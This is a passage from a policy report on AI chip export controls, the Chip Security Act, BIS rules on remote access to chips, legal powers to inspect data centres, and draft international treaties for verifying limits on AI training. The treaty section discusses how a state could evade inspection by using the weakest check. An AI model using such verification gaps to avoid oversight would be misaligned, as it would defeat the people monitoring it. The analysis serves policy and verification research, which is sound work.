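**Off-switches and geofencing.** An off-switch lets someone disable a chip, while geofencing makes it stop working outside an approved area. Under the June text, nothing in the Act should be read as directing the Secretary to require either of these, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The Act would therefore not force Nvidia to redesign its chips.

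This wording does not ban off-switches. The same clause preserves the Secretary's other powers under export law, so BIS might still try to require an off-switch as a licence condition. Manufacturers could also add one voluntarily.

The Secretary could waive the requirements only after finding that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the Act. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

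### The bill's status in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Congress Docket's *Various Measures* (2026), an unofficial copy of the committee's record, gives the vote as 42–0. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, which is not counted. Committees often take a voice vote before a recorded one, which may explain the difference. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), confirms the approval but gives no count.

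Huizenga then offered the June text as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk, but that vote does not show that the House adopted the amendment. In mid-November, negotiators were still considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills for the Senate's version.

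The last obstacle to including it in the final bill appears to have been removed on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the chip measures for the first time. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach the three bills and needed only Scott's approval.

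Eastland's account comes from unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, who said the bills had changed very little. As of 4 December, leaders had not released the final text, so it was impossible to confirm that the June provisions had survived. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the President had to sign it. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, but it can drop individual measures before final passage. In 2025, Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort to remove a different chip bill, the GAIN AI Act.

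Eastland's summary of the Chip Security Act suggests that chips would need either location tracking or inventory monitoring. It is therefore too early to say that American law will require every exported AI chip to respond to pings.

### The dispute over the mandate

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him summarising their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

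Foster said Nvidia had never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests to confirm it. He also has an interest in showing that his bill is practical. Even if he remembers the conversations accurately, the engineers may have meant only that they could build the feature, not that it would work reliably in every country or withstand a determined smuggler. The SIA also represents companies whose hardware may be less suitable.

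The whole mandate in the June text is hard to call "infeasible", because companies already conduct audits and inventories, and the first regulations could demand only methods that were feasible when the Act became law. The SIA's claim of infeasibility is stronger against a requirement to use PLV worldwide, because there is still little public evidence on PLV beyond simulations. Nvidia's decision on 30 November to make some foreign cloud companies use Fleet Intelligence shows that it considers at least some tracking practical, but it has not shown that the software meets the bill's standard.

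The hearing listed on the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America's AI Advantage* page took place three days later. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export law. According to The Korea Times, Huang blamed a supply chain that was too complicated to track and attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer". He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips but was still investigating, as was the Justice Department.

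If Nvidia cannot follow its products through three sales, as Huang explained, a law that holds it responsible for all of them may look unfair. But that is also the reason to require a record of each sale, because no company in the chain now has to compile one. The hearing produced no technical evidence about whether tracking works. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott asking whether American companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

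Companies also object to the cost. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a landmark network would cost at most $12.5 million a year, which is small compared with Nvidia's sales. But audits would cost more per site, and every seller would need staff to handle records and reports. The June text requires the Commerce Department to analyse these costs before it chooses a method. The text includes no extra money for BIS, so companies might pay for good data that BIS has too few staff to investigate.

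The objection about customer trust is harder to answer. China has already accused Nvidia of putting tracking technology and backdoors in its chips, and a legal requirement to verify locations would make such accusations more credible to other buyers. Some might choose chips from a country without such a requirement. Supporters can reply that the Act would not require anyone to install an off-switch, and that the Secretary must give priority to security risks when considering stronger mechanisms. An inventory or a signed reply to a ping also need not give the United States control over the chip.

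Tracking might help some customers buy more chips. The U.S. Senate bill of May 2025 anticipated larger and faster shipments to partner countries once chips had security mechanisms. The June text asks the Commerce Department to recommend changes that would allow more flexible exports of such chips, but does not oblige it to relax any rule, so customers would have to accept tracking without a guarantee of easier access.

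A US-held list of chip users and locations could reveal a company's plans or the site of a foreign government project. PLV does not reveal what a chip is computing, but the proposed records would name the chip's current user as well as its location. The June text applies the confidentiality rules of existing export law to this information and requires the Secretary to explain how companies can comply in countries that restrict data transfers abroad. These provisions offer reasonable protection against publication but would not reassure a government that objects to the United States holding the list at all.

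### When a resold chip in Malaysia goes silent

Suppose the June text has become law, and the Secretary has chosen PLV for Malaysia and included the reporting duty. In 2028, a Malaysian cloud company lawfully buys 200 AI chips from an American server maker. They cost about $6 million, based on the price of about $30,000 each in Chinese university records that C4ADS studied. Six months later, the company sells the chips to a smaller Malaysian firm, and a month after that, none of them responds to a ping. They could plausibly have gone to China, since Asianet Newsable describes a 2025 indictment over chips that allegedly reached China through Thailand and Malaysia.

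The resale is an in-country transfer, so the chips must still have a working mechanism. BIS can require the first company to name the buyer for its records. The company may also need permission to sell, depending on the licence, if there was one, and the rules in force at the time. If the company knows that the buyer intends to send the chips to China, the sale is illegal regardless.

The landmark operator would probably be the first to notice that the chips had stopped responding to pings. The June text leaves the Secretary to identify in the regulations which companies must report this. The August 2025 version would have required companies with an export licence to report it, which in this case would probably mean the server maker. In a final rule, the Secretary could instead choose Nvidia, because its firmware handles the pings. The responsible company would first get time to rule out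 a fault. If the Secretary had left the reporting duty out of the regulations, nobody would have to report the lost contact under the Act.

BIS could then order Nvidia and the server maker to hand over their records, and ask both Malaysian firms where the chips are. It could send an officer to the last confirmed address, but only with Malaysia's permission. The FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and the Justice Department could investigate possible crimes. Malaysian authorities might have their own reason to act, because Malaysia has required a permit to export or trans-ship AI chips of American origin since July 2025. Their officers could search a warehouse that BIS could not enter alone.

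If the Secretary had chosen yearly audits for Malaysia, there would be no missed pings to reveal the sale, which might go unnoticed for almost a year. Even with PLV, missed pings alone would not prove a violation. Investigators would need evidence of a specific breach, such as an unauthorised shipment, false records or a failure to report.

The Act would treat any breach of its rules as a violation of the 2018 export law. The maximum civil penalty under that law is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For chips worth $6 million, that would be $12 million. A person who deliberately broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS could also bar a company from receiving American exports.

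An American server maker that failed to report would have assets and managers within reach of an American court. The second Malaysian firm might have neither, and its owners could close it before anyone noticed the missing replies. Malaysia has an extradition treaty with the United States, but extradition generally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Investigators would also first have to identify the people behind the firm. The first Malaysian company would have the strongest reason to help find them if it wanted to keep buying American chips.

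## Legal powers to monitor data centres and their customers

Export law still applies to a chip in a foreign data centre, but it gives a regulator little power over the data centre itself or the customers who rent its machines. A state that wants to monitor both needs the power to make operators report their chips and electricity use and identify their customers, to enter and inspect sites, to install equipment such as cameras or network taps, and to share its findings with other governments. The main jurisdictions already have some of these powers, mostly from laws on cybersecurity, energy or trade.

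| Power | United States | European Union | China | Malaysia and Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of chips and electricity | Export records and energy surveys, but no general chip reports | Yearly energy reports, without a chip count | Broad powers to demand data | Malaysia has announced reports of GPU imports and power use |
| Customer identity | Through export law, for foreign sites | No general duty on cloud companies | Identity checks on customers of internet services | Mainly through suppliers that follow American rules |
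| Entry and inspection | With consent, a warrant or a special statute | Cybersecurity inspections of commercial sites | Police inspections of commercial sites | Mainly to investigate suspected trade offences |
| Installing equipment | As a licence condition | No general power | Operators must give the police technical help | No general power |
| Sharing findings abroad | If the Commerce Department finds it in the national interest | With countries that have agreed to keep them confidential | With government approval | By agreement between governments |

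### Powers borrowed from other laws

The US Commerce Department can demand records from anyone subject to export law, but that may not include a US data centre that buys its chips domestically, since it exports nothing. The Defense Production Act of 1950 is broader, letting the President require reports and inspect premises to administer the Act, though Congress renews the relevant parts only for limited periods.

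The Energy Information Administration, a federal statistics agency, can make large electricity users report their consumption. In January 2024 it tried to survey cryptocurrency mines under an emergency procedure that skipped the usual public comment. Mining companies sued, and a federal court in Texas temporarily blocked the survey. The agency then agreed to destroy the answers it had collected and start again through the ordinary procedure. It kept its power to run surveys, but a similar shortcut with data centres could delay a regulator by months.

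In the European Union, operators must report a data centre's energy use each year if its computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per installed H100, that is about 360 chips, so the reports should include many sites too small for satellites to recognise. But operators do not have to report how many AI chips they have, and sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The EU's main cybersecurity law, NIS2, also allows on-site inspections and random checks at commercial data centres, but only to check security. Its provisions on data-centre services do not cover a data centre that a company runs purely for its own use.

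Under regulations from 2018, Chinese police can enter companies that provide data-centre services and inspect their machine rooms. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data for an investigation. The Chinese government could therefore collect, without new legislation, much of the information a treaty might call for. The 2021 law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval.

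Countries that host data centres for foreign customers do not have to enforce American export controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips.

### Earlier American plans for reporting

The United States twice came close to creating its own reporting system. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The order responded to concerns about hackers renting American servers. In October 2023, President Biden extended the plan so that cloud companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

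The department published a proposed rule in January 2024. It would have required cloud companies to record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses, and to identify its ultimate owners. The department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The 2021 order remained, but it did not itself require cloud companies to check their customers.

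Biden's order also used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers and from owners of very large clusters. An owner had to report a cluster's location and total computing power if it could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At an H100's 16-bit speed, that is:

10<sup>20</sup> ÷ 990 trillion ≈ 101,000 H100s

At its 8-bit speed, about half as many would be enough. In September 2024 BIS proposed making these reports quarterly, but the executive order that the proposal was meant to carry out was revoked four months later. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have made cloud companies identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a very large model, but the governor vetoed it.

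These plans would have given the government some information about American data centres. The rule BIS adopted in November 2026 instead concerns foreign data centres and uses export law to obtain information about their customers.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. According to The National Law Review, that rule did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power, which left room for data centres in South-East Asia to serve Chinese customers. BIS responded with a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which it released in mid-November 2026 and which took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) describes the new rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. The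 law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue it.

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the site gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela.

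Renting the roughly 760 H100s needed to reach the threshold would cost a customer about $13 million a year at $2 per chip-hour, so the rule can affect fairly small AI companies. The 2023 reporting order applied only to clusters more than 60 times as large, even when chip performance is measured at 8-bit speed.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. But if a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, it would have 7,000 chips without any site exceeding the threshold. That is more than the groups of 5,000 that Scher and Thiergart worry about. If the company used the chips together to train one model, BIS might argue that it had linked the sites, but each operator would see only its own part and might not know that there was anything to report.

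It is also unclear how to count several customers at one site. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s, their total exceeds the threshold, though no single customer is near it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes adding up the access that all such companies receive. Katten, by contrast, advises operators to track the total for each customer group. BIS could settle this in its response to public comments, which it is accepting until 19 January 2027.

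The supplier must obtain information about how the data centre vets its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. BIS cannot order a Malaysian operator to share its customer files, but an operator that refuses may be unable to buy chips.

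According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the checks also apply when a customer from an unlisted country uses the site to train or provide models for a company from a listed one. A Singaporean reseller with only Singaporean shareholders could therefore bring a data centre under the rule. The supplier would have to learn about a customer's customer, which is difficult for the same reasons that chips are hard to follow through several resales.

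**Changes of use and the 90-day deadline.** An operator needs permission to start providing this much computing to a listed country's companies, even if its chips arrived lawfully years ago, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the foreign country. Data centres that provided such access before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster quotes the penalty for missing the deadline as "future export restrictions", which matter less to an operator that has all the chips it needs than to one planning to expand.

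Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Holland & Knight also reports a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals between entities that BIS has already approved. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the Commerce Department may impose import restrictions or Entity List designations if a country tolerates evasion.

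**Exemptions.** Suppliers need no licence to supply the five countries if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but they must report each month what they sent. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the reports contain: the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These details would be useful for a chip register, but the list does not include serial numbers, so BIS could not identify a particular chip from the reports alone. American ownership does not exempt a data centre from the separate control on remote access.

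That control has an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which only rank or suggest products and content, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Katten warns that BIS's introduction to the rule contradicts the exemption by suggesting that operators can continue serving such systems for only 90 days without a licence. The exemption is also hard to check without some form of workload verification.

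The new control does not appear to cover data centres in the United States, because a chip that stays in the country is never exported. A Chinese company turned away by a data centre in Johor could still ask one in Texas for the same computing power.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader scheme that BIS published in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, and countries under arms embargoes faced a near-total ban. Most other countries each had a total allowance of 790 million TPP until the end of 2027, about 50,000 H100s, which didn't include small orders or purchases by approved data-centre companies. The rule also controlled exports of the weights (the internal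 numbers set by training) of the most powerful closed models.

Companies were due to comply from May 2025, but that month BIS announced it would not enforce the scheme. The text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, and companies could not be sure which parts still mattered. The licence requirements for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which BIS confirmed in May 2026, remained in force because they predated the Diffusion Rule.

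The replacement covers fewer countries but is stricter on small orders. WilmerHale notes that the Diffusion Rule's small-order exemption let a company buy more than twice the new 12 million TPP threshold without a licence. The November rule also ended the programme set out in BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (October 2024), which let foreign data centres apply for advance approval to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Approved sites had to accept reviews by American officials. BIS can still make inspections a condition of individual licences, but it no longer has a standard arrangement in which operators accept them in return for easier access to chips.

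### Whether BIS can regulate rented computing

For years BIS advised that export law did not cover renting out computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this view to a January 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a cloud company sends its customer no goods, software or technology. The customer sends in data and gets results back while the chip stays where it is.

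Congress also seems to have thought that BIS needed more power. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the 2018 export law to cloud access. Li (2026) reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the change. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless the current one passes it first.

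BIS can reasonably reply that it is regulating the use of an American chip, and that the rental contract is only evidence of that use. The 2018 law covers a change in how someone uses an exported item within a foreign country, as well as a change of owner.

The reply is strongest for new shipments, since BIS has long required licences for exports that it knows are for a forbidden use. It is weaker when a foreign operator accepts a new customer for chips it already owns, because neither the chips nor their owner has changed. It is weakest for the 90-day deadline because, as WilmerHale observes, BIS does not identify which existing prohibition those licences would exempt a data centre from.

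BIS also claims that its 2023 rule always covered chips sent abroad for a Chinese company that would rent more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The National Law Review mocks the claim as the discovery of a prohibition that nobody had noticed. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS had told bona fide data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules that they did not have to stop their existing use. A company accused of an old violation could cite that guidance and the earlier opinions to argue that it had no fair warning.

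A legal challenge would still be difficult. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the 2018 law exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before making a rule. The law also exempts BIS from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal regulations in court. A company could argue that BIS had gone beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, and since 2024 American courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. But few chip suppliers will want to sue the agency that decides their licence applications. A new statute would settle BIS's authority more reliably and could also cover data centres in the United States.

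### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia can demand information from data centres on its territory without relying on American law. The Vanguard USA reports that in November 2026 the country's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Officials could check the two figures against each other. If an operator declares 10,000 H100s and says they are all running, the computing equipment should draw about 14 megawatts. A reading of 7 megawatts would suggest that many of the chips are idle or not at the site.

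The same check might have raised questions about Megaspeed. The roughly 50,000 GPUs missing from Nvidia's count would draw about 70 megawatts if they were H100s running in declared data centres. But a dishonest operator could claim the chips were in storage, or fill the building with other equipment that uses as much electricity. Officials would still need to visit some sites and test the chips, as they would with a register.

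Disclosing imports and power use would not identify customers. A Malaysian data centre could report both correctly while renting every chip to a Chinese company. Such a rental may be lawful in Malaysia even where it breaks the American rule. The plan's value to BIS also depends on whether Malaysia shares the reports. Sharing them could make American licences easier to get by giving BIS better information, but Malaysia also has a reason to hold back, since many of its data centres depend on foreign customers.

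### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators unusually strong powers over AI developers, but these powers concern models rather than data centres. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, including the number of training operations and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The European Commission's AI Office can demand this documentation. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will.

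If the documents are not enough to judge whether a company has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

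The Act concerns models because it is mainly a product law. Its duties, which include documenting how a model was trained, generally begin when a company puts the model on the European market, wherever the company trained it. A developer that trains a model in Frankfurt but offers it only in Asia may therefore owe the AI Office nothing. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models include no right to search the building that houses them or count its chips. National authorities can enter business premises under the EU's product-safety rules, but they do so to check finished AI systems, not to find secret training runs.

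The documentation could still support monitoring if officials compared it with energy reports. They would have reason to question a developer that declared a small training run at a site with an unexplained 50-megawatt load. However, the EU would need new legislation to send inspectors into data centres to look for undeclared training.

### Entering business premises

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace-safety inspectors needed either consent or a warrant to enter a company's premises. They did not have to suspect the company of a crime to get a warrant, because a judge could issue one if a neutral plan, such as a random draw, had selected the site. A data-centre inspection system that chose sites at random would fit this standard well.

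The US Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. *New York v. Burger* (1987) applied this exception to vehicle dismantlers, provided the law limited when, where and how inspectors could search. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court refused to extend it to hotels. Los Angeles had required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and the Court held that owners must first have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. Cloud companies' customer records resemble guest registers, so a law giving officials access would probably need a similar safeguard.

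European law is comparable. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that France had violated the European Convention on Human Rights when its competition inspectors searched companies' offices under very broad powers and without a judge's prior authorisation. The EU has since run surprise competition inspections with court review afterwards. A well-drafted statute could therefore authorise data-centre inspections in both the United States and Europe. A government could also obtain consent by making access a condition of a licence.

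A treaty alone would not give the United States enough legal power to monitor data centres, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that treaties cannot override constitutional rights. When the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law providing for warrants if a company refused to admit inspectors. An AI treaty would need similar legislation.

Requiring permanent monitoring equipment in data centres raises a question of property as well as privacy. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that a New York law took landlords' property by forcing them to accept a small cable-television installation, so they were owed compensation. Sensors or network taps that stay in a data centre look similar. Under *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), a government has more room to require access as a condition of a permit, if the condition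 is closely related to the permit's purpose. Congress could therefore pay data-centre owners for the space, or make the equipment a condition of a licence to operate large clusters.

### Secrets, personal data and contracts

A company's trade secrets can also count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed secrets that a company had submitted under a promise of confidentiality. Federal employees who reveal such secrets without legal authority can go to prison. These rules do not prevent inspections, but a statute would have to say which findings officials could pass to foreign inspectors and who would compensate companies for leaks. The American law on chemical weapons inspections lets companies sue the US government in some cases when inspectors disclose their secrets. Equipment that reveals only a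 verdict, as Cankaya proposes, would also give inspectors less information to disclose.

Data protection law matters little for serial numbers or power readings, but much more for customer records and chat logs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data to other countries. Under the regulation, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, although other legal grounds for a transfer may exist. A European data centre can tell an American chip supplier which companies rent its machines, but it would have to be more careful about naming those companies' individual owners. A treaty could supply the legal basis for sharing personal data.

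In the United States, the Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024) bars or limits transactions that would give certain countries, including China, access to Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk. An official inspection is not obviously such a transaction, but a contract with a Chinese-owned inspection company might be. The rule exempts transactions required by federal law or some international agreements, so Congress could remove the doubt when approving a treaty.

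Customer contracts are easier to change. Cloud companies usually promise to keep their customers' business confidential except where the law requires disclosure. A demand from the operator's own government normally falls under that exception, but a request from an American supplier to a data centre in Thailand may not. Katten recommends contracts that forbid use by companies from the listed countries and give operators the right to audit, suspend or drop a customer. Operators can put these terms in new contracts at once, but adding them to existing contracts requires the customer's consent or a change in the law.

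BIS (2026) has already used licence conditions for the same purpose in China. Its January rule on chips such as the H200 requires checks against unauthorised remote users as one of the conditions for a licence.

### Classified and state-owned sites

Most of these powers do not cover military data centres. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. American officials cannot show foreign inspectors classified information without authorisation, and China's state secrets law imposes similar limits. A government can order its own agencies to admit its own inspectors. The obstacle to domestic inspection is therefore political as much as legal, but foreign governments would have little reason to trust the findings.

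Monitoring is harder still when a foreign government owns the data centre. BIS can refuse to license more chips for the site and can punish a private supplier that breaks the rules, but it cannot send officers into a ministry's building without permission. If a company runs the site under a secrecy order, its consent is not enough, because it has no right to waive the order. Foreign inspectors could enter only if the government that controls the site agreed, either to a single visit or to a treaty specifying which rooms they could see.

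## Designing an international inspection system

Foreign inspectors can enter a government's data centres only on terms that the government has accepted, so a treaty has to set out what they may check and what happens if they find something wrong. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), published by MIRI in November 2025, contains a complete draft treaty. It would prohibit anyone from developing AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task until the dangers are under control. The United States and China would lead an Executive Council, which would oversee a technical body that runs the monitoring. Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as guesses, but the draft is specific enough to show what each choice would require of inspectors.

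### What the treaty limits

The draft bans training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, the developer must let the technical body examine the code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty.

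The limit determines the smallest site that inspectors have to worry about. The table assumes that a violator trains for 100 days on H100s, each running at 40% of its 16-bit speed and drawing 1.4 kilowatts.

| Limit in operations | H100s needed to reach it | Power | How inspectors might find an undeclared site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 | 41 megawatts | Satellites, if the chips are in one place |
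| 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | Chip records and informants, since satellites often miss sites this small |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | Chip records and informants, with fewer people who know about the site |

A fixed limit also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If they keep improving threefold a year, a single H100 could do more after three years than 16 could at the start. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, but a few people working on a new method with ordinary computers would be very hard to detect.

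A treaty could instead require developers to test powerful models before releasing them widely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers such rules and concentrates on work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors could then ignore most small clusters, but at large ones they would need to identify the model, data and code to run the tests.

### Which sites count and what states declare

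The draft covers any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. One GB200 rack would count, and so would three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their 8-bit speed would take a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. They concede that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

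Each state would have to give the technical body a register of its covered clusters within 120 days, listing the type, number and location of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. Owners could not scrap chips, even broken ones, without supervision. Chip plants that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop production.

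*Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates declarations of who owns large clusters from declarations of how they use them. Ownership is less sensitive, since a list of buildings does not help a rival copy a model. Inspectors would then need to establish that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that no large clusters are missing from the list.

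A state planning to cheat would look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a secret run at a declared site but only a 30% chance of finding a secret site, the state would build a secret site, and better equipment at the declared ones would not make inspectors more likely to find it.

### Moving chips and switching them off

The draft also gives states 120 days to bring all covered clusters into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay in place under their present owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors should be able to reach any site from an international airport within 12 hours. The technical body could order a state to use fewer sites.

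The deadline looks too short for moving the chips. One million H100s would need about 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity, more than twice that of Amazon's Indiana campus, and new sites of that size take well over a year to build. Scher and colleagues accept that states may have to add capacity, and mention a staged alternative: monitoring would begin within ten days at sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and within the following 30 at those with more than 10,000. Owners could also put chips into guarded storage until there was room, though they would lose the income.

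The draft calls for continuous checks on how owners use the chips at declared sites. Inspectors could combine cameras, power and network measurements, reruns of declared work and, eventually, controls on the chips. The technical body could also limit the speed of connections between chips. If it concluded that these measures did not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

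Because of that rule, Scher and colleagues can call their plan technically sufficient with today's equipment. An inspector can confirm that a machine is off by disconnecting its power supply, sealing the rack and pointing a camera at it. But at $2 per chip-hour, keeping 100,000 H100s off for a year would cost about $1.75 billion in lost computing, so owners would press the technical body to accept weaker evidence. Each member of the Executive Council can also veto the body's decisions, so the United States or China could apparently keep its own chips running.

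### What inspectors could do, and how soon

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of monitoring, each of which would address all four checks by itself if fully developed. One layer uses security features on the AI chips. Two use separate equipment, one with network taps and the other with sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work.

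The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. Real chances would not be independent, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them. AI systems that take over engineering work would also reduce the number of people who know about a violation.

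Inspectors could learn the most from the on-chip layer, but it may also require replacing the most hardware. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's protected computing and related security features. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The table compares the proposals with the Oxford Martin report of July 2025 by Harack and colleagues.

| Proposal | Possible soon | After development work | With new hardware |
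|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Counting and moving chips, resident inspectors, switching chips off | Secure monitoring on the chip, in two to five years | Remote monitoring without moving chips, after owners replace or retrofit them |
| Harack and colleagues | Pooling AI resources; sharing knowledge or chips if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Rules on computation in data centres, after five years of serious effort | Simple verification devices and a data centre that both sides have checked, as part of that effort |
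| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work | Network taps, sensors and the software to interpret them | Secure AI chips; the strongest network taps also need redesigned parts beside the chip |

The proposals disagree less than they appear to in the table. Harack and colleagues ask whether states can verify compliance with rules on computation while keeping the chips running and protecting secrets, even if training spreads easily across small sites and algorithms improve quickly. Scher and colleagues avoid much of that problem by proposing to switch off whatever inspectors cannot check. A government that wanted its military and companies to keep using their chips would therefore have to wait for the development work, so the five-year estimate is more relevant to it.

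### Nuclear and chemical inspections

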